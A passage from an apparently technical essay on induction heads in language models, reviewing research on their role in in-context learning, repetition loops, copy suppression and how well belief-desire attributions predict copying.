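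These losses may be compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that removing induction heads did little damage to learning from examples. Sabry and Belz also removed induction heads that had high function vector scores, and they included some tasks where the answer appears in the input, which induction heads should help with.

### Do induction heads account for most in-context learning?

The answer depends on what counts as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by the fall in loss along a text (the token-loss difference) because this doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that the measure can't isolate particular abilities. By this measure, their claim has held up fairly well. Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function vector heads do in most of the models tested, and the sudden rise disappears when copying can't help. The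 claim is best supported for small models, and no ablation has shown that induction heads produce more than half of the token-loss difference in a large one.

The evidence is even stronger for verbatim copying of arbitrary text. Removing token induction heads ruins a model's ability to copy random tokens, and models trained in a way that discourages copying have few strong induction heads and poor accuracy on random lists.

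The original claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning looks mostly wrong when the model has to learn a task from examples. In larger models, function vector heads matter more than induction heads for this. A model with few strong induction heads can learn abstractive tasks, where the answer isn't in the input, about as well as an ordinary model. Induction heads still help when the answer is in the input, and models with unusual architectures may rely on them more.

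A defender of the original claim could reply that it covered heads that match text by resemblance as well as heads that copy literally. Concept induction heads fit the first description quite well. Some researchers also call function vector heads a kind of induction head, because these heads seem to apply a pattern to abstract variables. If all of these count as induction heads, induction might well account for most in-context learning.

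But the broader definition makes the claim much less useful for prediction. The test on repeated random tokens identifies heads that copy literally, and we can't tell from a head's score on it whether the head translates words or represents a task. If a model has literal induction heads, we can predict that it will repeat an arbitrary list, but we have little basis for predicting whether it can work out from five examples that it should give the opposite of a word.

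Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments that changed training used models with at most 2.8 billion. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less for learning from examples as models grow. This suggests that the heads play a small role in the largest current models, but nobody has published the same ablations at that scale.

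## Does copying go on when it makes the output worse?

Nothing in the induction circuit checks whether copying helps. If the circuit is a good guide to behaviour, we should expect a model to copy even when this makes its predictions or its own writing worse.

The first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage is a small example, which models predicted worse after the phase change. "Mrs" had already appeared twice, followed by "Dursley" both times, so an induction head promotes "Dursley" at the expense of every other name. Olsson and colleagues offered this single passage as an illustration, not as systematic evidence.

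Training can produce a circuit that sometimes makes the output worse by copying, because copying can still lower the average loss. Suppose a model without induction heads gives "Dursley" and "Potter" a probability of 10 percent each after "Mrs", and copying changes these to 60 and 4 percent. When "Dursley" comes next, copying lowers the loss by ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8 nats. When "Potter" comes next, copying raises the loss by ln(0.10/0.04), or about 0.9 nats. If the next word is always one of these two names, copying lowers the average loss as long as "Dursley" comes next more than about a third of the time.

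In this example, copying makes the model predict only one word badly, in a text that somebody else wrote. Copying can do more damage when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input.

### How a loop sustains itself

Language models sometimes repeat a word, sentence or paragraph until they reach a length limit. Suppose a model has written "The museum is located in the old town" and happens to start the same sentence again. At the second "is", an induction head attends to the "located" that followed the first "is" and makes the model more likely to write it again. If the model completes the second copy and starts a third, the head has two earlier matches, both followed by "located". Its attention to "located" grows, so a third copy is more likely than the second was. Each copy adds another match, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement.

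A calculation like the earlier one with "copper" and "ladder" shows how quickly the probability can rise. Suppose that each matching position has a score of 6 and that 1,000 other positions have a score of 0. After m copies,

attention on "located" = m × e^6 / (m × e^6 + 1,000)

Suppose also that "located" would have a probability of one in 1,000 without copying, and that the head would add 12 to that word's logit if all the head's attention were on it. With less attention, the head adds proportionally less. The table leaves out the few extra positions that each new copy adds.

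| Earlier copies | Attention on "located" | Probability of "located" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 3% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 42% |
| 5 | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a single repetition is usually harmless while several can trap a model in a loop. Whether the model can escape also depends on how it chooses tokens. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so it can't leave the loop once every token of the repeated sentence is the most probable at its position. If it samples from its probabilities, it can still escape. When each repeated token has a probability of 94 percent, the model produces a different one after about 16 tokens on average, but at 99.9 percent this takes about 1,000.

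Real models may get stuck repeating text faster than the table suggests, because they copy more reliably after a long match than after a single matching token. Once a whole sentence has repeated, every token in the next copy follows a long stretch that matches earlier text.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports early measurements of self-reinforcement. In model-generated text, the probability of the token "located" rose with almost every repetition. For the main measurements, the researchers repeated sentences by hand and recorded the token probabilities in the next copy. Generated loops were harder to measure because the model didn't always get stuck, and its copies often contained stray tokens or small changes. The trend was the same in both cases and fits the induction circuit well, but the researchers measured only the model's output, which can't show which components produce the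 trend.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, looked at attention during loops in long texts. They found that some heads lock onto a short stretch at the end of the text and keep attending to it. Their explanation of why this is stable applies to models with rotary position encoding, where the score between two positions depends on the query, the key and the distance between them. If the text repeats every P tokens, the queries and keys also nearly repeat every P tokens, and the distances stay the same. Therefore

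score from position t to position i ≈ score from position t − P to position i − P

Each cycle then has almost the same attention pattern as the one before, and the model produces the same tokens again.

Xu and colleagues also intervened on the store of keys and values that a model keeps for earlier tokens during generation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When their method detects a loop, it deletes most of the repeated stretch from this store, while keeping the start of the text and a thin sample of the rest. They tested it with greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops, such as requests to extract names from long news articles in a strict format. The share of outputs that looped fell by more than 90 percentage points.

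This result follows from the induction circuit, since a head can't match text it can no longer attend to. But it would also follow from any other mechanism that depends on the repeated text. Xu and colleagues describe the locked heads by where they attend during a loop, which isn't enough to identify them as induction heads.

### Do induction heads cause the loops?

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that induction heads keep copying when it makes the output worse, in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They define "toxicity" as the tendency of induction heads to dominate the model's logits during repetition, so that other heads have almost no influence on the next token. In the "located" example, the head would be toxic by this definition once its contribution outweighed everything favouring a different word.

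Researchers reduced the output of the induction heads in the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a logarithmic formula with an adjustable strength c. With c = 1, the model still repeated too much. With c = 10, it repeated less but became worse at learning from examples. They reported a good balance at c = 2, where perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 2.25, compared with 2.21 for the unaltered model. The loss differed by only about 0.02 nats. Halving the heads' output instead gave a perplexity of 2.31.

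These results suggest that induction heads contribute to loops, but deserve little weight because the paper gives two different values for the best setting of c, and its first author withdrew it in December 2025. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that they identified the heads with artificial copying tasks, which may not resemble natural repetition.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, provide better evidence because they compared induction heads with randomly chosen heads. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 100 texts in which greedy decoding had led to repetition, then generated them again, switching off some heads at the point where the repetition began.

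Removing the top 3 percent of induction heads, 31 out of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Removing random heads also reduced it, though less. Removing a larger share of the induction heads brought the repetition back. So induction heads seem to help cause these loops, but other heads contribute too, and the model can loop without its strongest induction heads.

Some of the reduction may also be a side effect of general damage, since a model that can no longer write properly might stop looping simply because of that. In a separate test, the model saw ten labelled strings of letters or pairs of words and had to label another. In one version, it had to recognise that "XHXH" repeats and "ZEWF" doesn't. Removing the same 3 percent of induction heads cut the share of patterned inputs it recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points, and some of its outputs were broken.

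Doan and colleagues also studied repetition neurons, which are single units in the MLPs that become more active when a text starts to repeat. For each neuron, they calculated

repetition score = average activation in the 30 tokens after repetition starts − average activation in the 30 tokens before

The researchers ranked the neurons by this score, using 1,000 repetitive texts. Switching off high-scoring neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced repetition by up to 40 percent, but it also badly damaged pattern recognition and translation. Switching off those in the middle layers also reduced repetition and did little damage. Translation quality fell by less than one point on the standard BLEU scale, compared with up to 12 points for the late-layer neurons.

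The team suggests that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which push the model to continue it. Removing both groups harmed pattern recognition more than removing either one. This fits the idea, but it would also happen if the two groups worked independently. If the idea is right, the minimal circuit leaves out a step that matters for loops, and the middle-layer result suggests that researchers can weaken this step without destroying the model's ability to match patterns.

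The neurons' positions give only mixed support. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared which layers contain repetition neurons and which contain induction heads. In Gemma-2B, the two groups were concentrated in some of the same layers, although induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer. In the Pythia and Llama models, the layers didn't clearly match. This is weak evidence either way, because neurons don't have to be in the same layers as the heads that activate them.

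Researchers can also produce repetition without altering the induction heads. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) describes artificially activating "repetition features", patterns of activity inside a model that accompany repetition. This made GPT-2 small repeat itself more, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were harder to disturb. Induction heads might normally activate these features, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for the heads in natural loops.

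However, one result suggests that induction heads are not the main source of all repetition. If they were, switching them off should lower repetition. Instead, switching off the six strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small raised a measure of local repetition by 0.31, while switching off other heads hardly changed it. For example, the intact model continued "The capital of India is" with "home", and the model without the six induction heads continued it with "India". The measure counts repeated tokens within short windows, so it picks up a single repeated word as well as a long loop.

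### Repetition from two different mechanisms

These results may conflict because models have more than one way to repeat themselves. In April 2025, researchers tested this by comparing two kinds of loop in Pythia models. They produced the first by giving the model ordinary text and letting it continue until it began to repeat, and the second by using prompts whose examples called for copying.

The outputs looked alike, but the activity inside the main model, Pythia 1.4B, differed. When the prompt called for copying, a few attention heads did most of the copying, and these heads had become more specialised during training. The model's confidence started low and rose around the second cycle. This is roughly the pattern self-reinforcing induction would produce.

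Loops that followed ordinary text appeared early in training and had no clear circuit. Activity was spread over many heads, the model was confident from the first cycles, and much of the attention went to tokens that carried little information. The researchers suggest that the model falls back on this kind of repetition when it can't find anything relevant in the text. After several cycles, the two kinds of loop became more similar, possibly because the model relied more on the repeated text.

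The difference was smaller in Pythia 70M, where the same two heads were important in both cases. Natural loops were also common, occurring on about 83 percent of ordinary prompts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 99 percent in the smallest one. The comparison relied on attention patterns, token probabilities and different ways of sampling, so it is stronger evidence that the two processes differ than of what causes either one.

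Another possible cause is repetitive training text. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetition. This is compatible with an explanation based on induction heads, because repetition in the training text also makes those heads form. It is less clear whether the text alone determines how much a model repeats itself.

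Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models to find out. The test starts with two random tokens and adds the model's most probable next token. It then drops the oldest token, so that the model always sees two, and repeats the process. Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 starting pairs per model and counted how often it ended with one token repeating forever.

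Models of similar size gave very different results even when trained on the same dataset. In Pythia 160M, 43 percent of the starting pairs led to a self-repeating token, compared with only 5 percent in GPT-Neo 125M, which is also a transformer. These differences persisted in larger versions of both models. Pythia models and the larger GPT-Neo models most often arrived at a line break, but usually only the Pythia models kept producing line breaks.

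So neither the training text nor the model's size determines whether it repeats itself in this test. Vera Zúñiga didn't identify what does, and the models also differed in other ways, such as their training schedules. The test didn't examine induction heads, and an input of two tokens gives them nothing to match unless the tokens are the same. Induction can't explain why a model first produces a line break, although it might help the model keep producing them.

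The results may also be weak evidence about loops in ordinary writing. In an earlier test, the self-repeating endings disappeared in four of six models once the models had the last 16 tokens as context.

### Why does a loop start?

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but it can begin only after the text has repeated at least once. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are useful for studying what leads up to that first repetition because they loop often.

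In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

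All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. In one family, the rate was 76 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37 percent for one with 32 billion. Most of the models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51 percent of attempts at hard problems and 13 percent of attempts at easy ones.

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B. With greedy decoding, the smaller model looped in 30 percent of its answers and QwQ-32B in 4 percent. A perfect imitation of QwQ-32B would loop just as rarely as the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in what a model has learned are a key cause of loops.

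They describe two ways in which this can happen. In the first, the useful next step is hard to learn and a step that goes back over old ground is easy. Suppose the training text takes the useful step 70 percent of the time and goes back 30 percent of the time. If the model can't tell the useful step from four other possibilities, the best it can do is to divide the 70 percent among all five:

probability of each possible forward step = 0.70 / 5 = 0.14

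probability of going back = 0.30

Greedy decoding then goes back every time, even though the training text usually went forward. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial path-finding task with these proportions, and the models looped at low temperatures.

The second way occurs when several steps are about equally good. Small errors make the model slightly more likely to choose one of them, and it tends to make the same choice when a similar situation comes up again. This doesn't require any step to be hard to learn. In one solution, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake that led to a contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake and the contradiction several times.

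Pipis and colleagues also observed that a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as the text repeats. In their account, this growing confidence strengthens loops that have other causes. Their comparisons varied the models, problems and temperature but not the attention heads, so they don't show whether induction heads cause the growing confidence.

One of their examples clearly separates the start of a loop from its continuation. OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem about pairs of letters when it began restating the same fact endlessly. The researchers had QwQ-32B continue the text from just before the final loop, also with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made progress and didn't get stuck. Both models had the same earlier text to copy, so the presence of matching text can't explain why only one looped.

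Loops in lists of facts also seem to begin when a model has trouble finding what comes next. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked four Gemma 4 chat models for long lists, such as every episode of a television series. The smallest model's list of all 88 constellations was mostly correct for the first 47 entries, ending with "Virgo", but the remaining 41 entries were all "Volans".

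The minimal circuit explains the end of this list better than the moment when it went wrong. Suppose an induction head matches the punctuation before each name, and all the matches score equally. At entry 49, only one of the 48 earlier names is "Volans", so it gets about 2 percent of the attention. By entry 88, 40 of the 87 earlier names are "Volans", so it gets about 46 percent. Something else must have favoured "Volans" at first. The names seem to have been in alphabetical order, in which "Volans" is the second to last constellation, so the model had almost run out of names with 40 entries still to fill.

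Lazaridis and colleagues reduced such loops by permanently editing a few components of each model. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single MLP neuron removed the loops on the prompts used to choose the edit. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced looping outputs across all four models from 46 to 12 out of 384. Most of this improvement came from two models.

These experiments show that neurons and other MLP components can influence loops, but they didn't test whether induction heads cause loops. They also didn't find a single circuit behind all the loops. When the researchers analysed six other looping texts per model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had originally chosen. In some settings, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the selected ones.

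The two largest models still had trouble when Lazaridis and colleagues let them write for longer. They produced thousands of tokens correcting and rephrasing a fact they apparently couldn't recall, a behavior the researchers call doom looping. Copying may contribute to the repeated phrases, but suppressing it can't supply the missing fact.

A simpler remedy is to lower the probability of every token that has already occurred, but this also prevents useful repetition. With a strong penalty, one of the Gemma models stopped writing working code. It replaced the valid command "writeln!" with "writable!", which doesn't exist, because it had already used "writeln!".

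### Which harmful repetitions does the circuit predict?

Knowing about the induction circuit helps most in predicting word-for-word repetition that has already begun. If a text contains the same sentence three times, we can predict that a fourth copy has become more likely, even if it would make the text worse. We can also predict that greedy decoding will make the loop harder to escape and that hiding the earlier copies will make it easier. The ablations in Llama-3.1-8B are evidence that induction heads help cause such loops, but not that they are the only cause.

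The circuit is much less useful for predicting when a model will start to loop. Model size, task difficulty and whether the model can identify what should come next are better predictors. The minimal circuit matches tokens, so it doesn't account for reasoning that returns to the same idea in new words.

Most repeated phrases don't turn into loops. A news report can mention "the prime minister" ten times, and a model continuing the report will usually write something new after the eleventh mention. The minimal circuit promotes whatever followed the phrase earlier, so other parts of the model must often outweigh or suppress it.

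## When several continuations are possible, which one is copied, and when does the model hold back?

After ten mentions of "the prime minister", the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] can support up to ten different continuations. It doesn't predict which one a model will copy, or whether it will copy any.

### Three rules for one input

In the text "Ann left San Francisco. Bob left San Francisco. Cal reached San Diego. Dee reached San", "Francisco" has followed "San" twice, and "Diego" has followed it once, most recently. The table compares the predictions of three more specific rules for this text and for a version ending with "Dee left San".

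| Rule | Ending "Dee reached San" | Ending "Dee left San" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy what followed the latest "San" | Diego | Diego |
| Copy what followed "San" most often | Francisco | Francisco |
| Copy from the occurrence with the longest match | Diego | Francisco |

A transformer could follow any of these rules. The task that Sanford and colleagues used for their one-layer proof requires copying from the latest occurrence, and two layers are enough to match on several preceding tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer that copies the most frequent continuation by counting pairs of adjacent symbols and comparing the counts. To find out which rule a model follows, we therefore have to look at what training produces.

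### Learning the frequencies

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on a task where frequency is the best guide. Each training text was a sequence made from two or three symbols. A Markov chain generated it, which means that the probability of each symbol depended only on the symbol before it. The researchers drew new probabilities at random for every text, so a model could learn them only from the text itself. The best prediction is then

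probability that j comes next after i = (times j has followed i + 1) / (times any symbol has followed i + number of symbols)

The formula adds ones because all sets of probabilities are equally likely before any evidence. If only "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" could follow "San", the formula would give them probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 in our example. "Antonio" gets some probability even though it hasn't occurred.

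Two-layer models came close to this optimum. At the end of training, the second layer attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so its output reflected how often each one had followed it. Edelman and colleagues call these heads statistical induction heads.

The models reached this solution in stages. They began by giving every symbol the same probability, then quickly learned to use the overall frequency of each symbol in the text. After a long period with little improvement, they abruptly switched to using the frequencies of symbol pairs, which a one-layer model never did.

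The simpler rule, using overall symbol frequencies, seems to have delayed learning of the better one, using pair frequencies. When the researchers changed the training texts so that overall frequencies carried no information, models learned pair frequencies faster, even when tested on the original kind of text. In another version, each symbol depended on the two before it. Models with three heads per layer then progressed from using pairs to using triples, while models with one head per layer did no better than predictions based on pair frequencies.

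Only counts can help in this task, so the result doesn't show that heads in language models follow frequencies when the text offers better clues, such as a longer match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows how a single head can combine frequency with match length, by giving each earlier occurrence a weight that grows exponentially with how much of the context matches. Suppose matching "San" multiplies the weight by e^a, and matching the word before it as well multiplies it by a further e^b. If we ignore positions that don't follow "San", then for the ending "Dee reached San"

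attention on "Diego" = e^(a + b) / (e^(a + b) + 2e^a) = e^b / (e^b + 2)

With b = 0, "Diego" gets a third of the attention, which matches its frequency. With b = 2 it gets 79 percent, and with b = 5 it gets 99 percent. Copying by frequency and copying by longest match are therefore two ends of one scale, and training determines where a head falls on it.

Small transformers trained on suitable artificial text did spread their attention over full and partial matches in this way. They gave more weight to a match on the latest token than to a match on the token before it. In some of the models, attention to a special token at the start of the text added a constant to every count, much like the 1s added in the formula of Edelman and colleagues.

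### Longer matches in language models

Even induction heads in the same layer can fall at different points on this scale. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compares two such heads in GPT-2 small. On random tokens, one head's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once at least two tokens matched. The other head reached 0.7 with a single matching token. The researchers then took longer matches from real text and replaced one token so that only the latest token still matched. The first head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head still scored 0.43. In our example, the first head should concentrate on "Diego", while the second should spread its attention more evenly over all three names.

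A preference for longer matches also appears in Mistral-7B, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 of its attention heads on passages from four novels. Averaged over the heads, a token that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times as much attention as a typical token at the same distance. The ratio rose to 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens.

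If these averages applied to "Dee reached San", and distance made no difference, "Diego" would get 3.80 / (3.80 + 2 × 1.71), or about 53 percent of the attention on the three names. The longer match would therefore get slightly more attention than the more frequent name in the average head. In one of the strongest copying heads, the corresponding figures were 176.3 and 20.7, which would give "Diego" a clear lead, with about 81 percent.

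To use a longer match, a head needs information from further back than the previous token. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* examines where this information comes from. The models had to predict sequences made by shuffling blocks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", with random tokens in place of the letters. After "c", the next token is "a" in the second block and "b" in the third, so a model has to identify the current block. A harder version also arranged the blocks into longer repeated patterns.

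All three Qwen2.5 models in the main experiments, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the input alone. Some induction heads in later layers were adaptive, meaning that they attended more and more to tokens from the right kind of block as the sequence went on. Static induction heads in earlier layers kept attending to all the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The ablations described earlier showed that all three models depended heavily on their induction heads for these predictions.

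The researchers also switched off a single previous-token head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An induction head in the next layer still mostly attended to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right kind of block. Other heads must therefore have supplied the record of the previous token, while the missing head had been passing on information from further back. A chain of heads can pass on such information even if each one looks back only one token.

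*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* uses the term "context-matching heads" for heads whose output reveals whether the current block is the same as the previous one. Switching off all the heads that revealed this with more than 85 percent accuracy sharply reduced the accuracy of all three models. Switching off the same number of other heads reduced it much less.

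### Choosing by content

In some texts, none of the three rules gives the right answer. One test prompt in the same study describes seeing the Alamo in San Antonio, then the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Its last sentence is about how much the writer liked one of the cities after seeing the Alamo, and it stops at "San", so the next word should be "Antonio". The latest match is "Francisco", the two names are equally frequent, and the words before the final "San" don't match those before either earlier one. An adaptive head still attended more to "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to both.

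The researchers found the same pattern across 16 such prompts, each in two orders. A model could solve some of them with knowledge from training, such as where the Alamo is. Others used invented names, including one where the model had to choose which of two fictional planets the text described as sunnier. These tests measured where the heads attended, not how much they contributed to the model's answer.

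Oskin compared rules for choosing which continuation to copy in ordinary prose, measuring how much each improved a simple word-based forecast of Mistral-7B's top prediction. One rule used 16 selected heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current token. Copying what followed the occurrence these heads attended to improved the forecast by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 to 1 point for the longest match, 0.6 to 0.7 for the latest occurrence, and 0.2 to 0.6 for the most frequent continuation. The gains are small partly because the heads' rule applied at only 10 to 20 percent of positions.

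The heads and the longest-match rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule applied, the heads were right and the longest match was wrong. In roughly 80 percent of those cases, the occurrence the heads picked shared no preceding words with the current text, but it typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person. For example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", which had followed "to tell the" earlier in the scene.

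This suggests that heads favour longer matches when there are any and can otherwise select by content. But Oskin looked specifically at cases where the longest match had failed, so a lack of shared words is less surprising than it seems. Oskin also didn't switch any heads off. The analysis was limited to earlier occurrences of the same token, so the result doesn't cover concept induction heads, which copy by meaning.

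### Copy suppression

A model that can select the best earlier continuation may still need to write something new. If nothing matches, an induction head can attend to the start of the text and add almost nothing. In Mistral-7B, about 60 percent of all attention went to the start of the text or to similar tokens. This fallback doesn't help when there is a match but copying from it would be a mistake.

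McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a head in GPT-2 small that reduces copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers promote "love" because it has already occurred. The head then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. Unlike an induction head, which matches the current token to earlier ones, this head matches the token that the model is about to predict.

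When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except this mechanism, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They measured this on ordinary web text, not on examples chosen to show suppression. The head also opposes useful copying. On repeated random tokens, it lowered the model's prediction of the correct continuation more than any other head did, so copying in such a test happens despite this head. The researchers found weaker cases of suppression in Pythia models, but did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

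Suppression also makes ablations harder to interpret. When researchers remove a head that copies a word, later heads have less to suppress, so the word's probability falls by less than the missing head contributed. In one task with two names, this reduced suppression accounted for 39 percent of the compensation that McDougall and colleagues measured in later heads.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether suppressing heads act mainly against false statements. Its prompts state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then begin the same sentence again. GPT-2 gave the true answer for 412 of 10,000 prompts. When the researchers made two suppressing heads pay ten times as much attention to the false word, the count rose to 5,274.

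But when the first statement was true, the same change made GPT-2 less likely to repeat it, and it gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general. Much of the improvement on false statements came from prompts whose subject contained the true answer. GPT-2 was right on 71 percent of these and 23 percent of the others, so suppressing the copy of the false statement may often have let the model copy the answer from the subject instead.

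Wording mattered too. For every form of the second sentence, GPT-2 gave the fewest true answers when the first sentence had the same form. It gave 412 true answers with two plain sentences, and 2,186 when only the first was reworded to start with "Consider". We would expect this if longer matches strengthen copying.

### Copying before suppression develops

Copying and suppression can develop at different times, so researchers can observe a model that has one but not yet the other. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to track Pythia models through training. The right answer is "Mary", but copying can favour "John", which occurs twice.

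After 2,000 updates, the model with 160 million parameters ranked the right name higher in only 31.7 percent of cases, worse than guessing. Its average loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period and did not reveal the problem. Replacing the output of a selected group of copying heads with their average output on other sentences shifted the model's predictions towards the right name. The head that later suppressed the repeated name most directed under 1 percent of its attention to that name's second mention. A thousand updates later, this had risen to 85 percent, and the model had begun to recover.

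The researchers then put the suppressing head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 percent. Across three model sizes, this change produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. So changing the suppressing head alone can reverse a model's usual answer, even though the copying heads keep the same weights.

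Dahiya and Blondin selected the copying heads by their effect on this task, so some of them may not be induction heads. Removing the main suppressing head from the finished models still left accuracy between 78 and 99 percent, so other components also contribute to suppression. Related reversals occurred in GPT-2 and OLMo models, but the study did not establish that they had the same cause.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that suppression forms to correct crude copying that earlier heads have already learned. The order of development fits this suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the order could also come from the training text.

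### The same heads in two contexts

Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, asked people and models to complete sentences like "I will relocate to France or Germany or Italy or". In one version, the preceding context is that Lucas will relocate to France or Germany early in life, or to Italy or France later, so repeating "France" makes sense because it belongs to both plans. In the other, Lucas keeps thinking about visiting France, Germany and Italy, but especially France, so repeating it is redundant.

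People repeated the country 72 percent of the time in the first version and 28 percent in the second. Among 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, those above about 400 million generally made the same distinction, with one exception. The smaller Pythia 70M tended to repeat the latest country in the second version, giving answers like "Italy or Italy".

Boguraev and colleagues examined nine induction heads in Llama-2-7B that Feucht and colleagues had identified. These heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the introductory sentence in the first version but not in the second version, even though "France" occurs twice in both.

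A longer match explains much of this, though it may look as if the heads detect redundancy. The first introduction contains "Italy or France", so "Italy or" matches and leads to "France". The second introduction contains no "or". The effect of word order also supports this explanation. When the introduction had "France or Italy" instead, the heads attended to "France" much less, and the models repeated it less often. People showed no significant effect of order.

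The models also stored the context of each "France", so surface matching may not be the whole explanation. In a text about studying physics in one set of countries and maths in another, the researchers copied a model's internal state from one "France" into a later, ambiguous "France". This made the model more likely to continue with the subject associated with the copied "France". Heads that can read this information could tell two occurrences of the same word apart.

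The nine heads' scores come from a test on repeated random tokens, so they are the same whichever introduction comes before the sentence. They predict a tendency to copy, but not whether the model will write "France" after a particular introduction. To predict that, we also need to know what earlier layers supply to the heads' queries and keys, and whether later heads will suppress the word that the induction heads promote.

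## Would attributing beliefs and desires have predicted the copying?

Somebody who has never heard of induction heads could still try to predict a model's copying by asking what the model wants and what it believes. We predict other people this way all the time, and some philosophers and AI researchers recommend doing the same with language models. For copying, there is an argument that this method fails:

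1. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a system is worthwhile if it helps us predict what the system will do.
2. These predictions depend on goals. We expect the system to do whatever would serve its goals if its beliefs were true.
3. Language models copy earlier text even when copying serves no goal that we could plausibly ascribe to them.
4. Ascribing beliefs and desires therefore doesn't predict this copying, while the induction circuit does.

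The idea that we should attribute beliefs and desires to something only if this helps us predict its behaviour comes from Dennett, who illustrates it with a lectern. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use three criteria for a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. Its predictions must be accurate enough, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to derive. An apple's "desire" to fall makes predictions easy to derive, but we can tell when the apple has this desire only by watching it fall. Likewise, we can tell when a model has a "desire" to repeat itself only by watching it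 repeat itself.

Representationalist philosophers think beliefs are internal states that represent the world and play the right causal role, so a system could have beliefs even if attributing them predicted its behavior poorly. They could still accept the argument, because it is about how to predict copying, not whether models have minds.

It is hard to predict behaviour from beliefs without also assuming goals, because a belief implies no particular behaviour on its own. This holds even though the online essay *Making the “stance” explicit* reports gaining a lot from treating base models as having beliefs, but not much from treating them as having goals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The belief that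 a list has started again leads to the eleventh token only in a system that is trying to continue the list or to predict it.

The argument therefore depends mainly on whether models copy when no plausible goal would explain it. Three candidate goals are worth testing: helping the user, continuing the text as its author would, and predicting the next token accurately.

### Helping the user

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a stable goal of pleasing the user might explain why a chat model answers different prompts very differently. If a user sends a repeated list of random words without instructions, a helpful assistant would probably ask what to do with it. The chat model that Niu and colleagues tested usually just copied, but it received bare lists rather than messages, so it's debatable whether there was a user to help.

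Loops are a clearer problem for attributing beliefs and desires. A Gemma model that lists "Volans" 41 times in a row doesn't help anyone. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model could have a stable goal and still give inconsistent outputs if it doesn't always say what it believes. That might explain why a model gives different users different opinions, but it doesn't explain the loop, since repeating the name of a constellation 41 times neither pleases nor deceives the reader.

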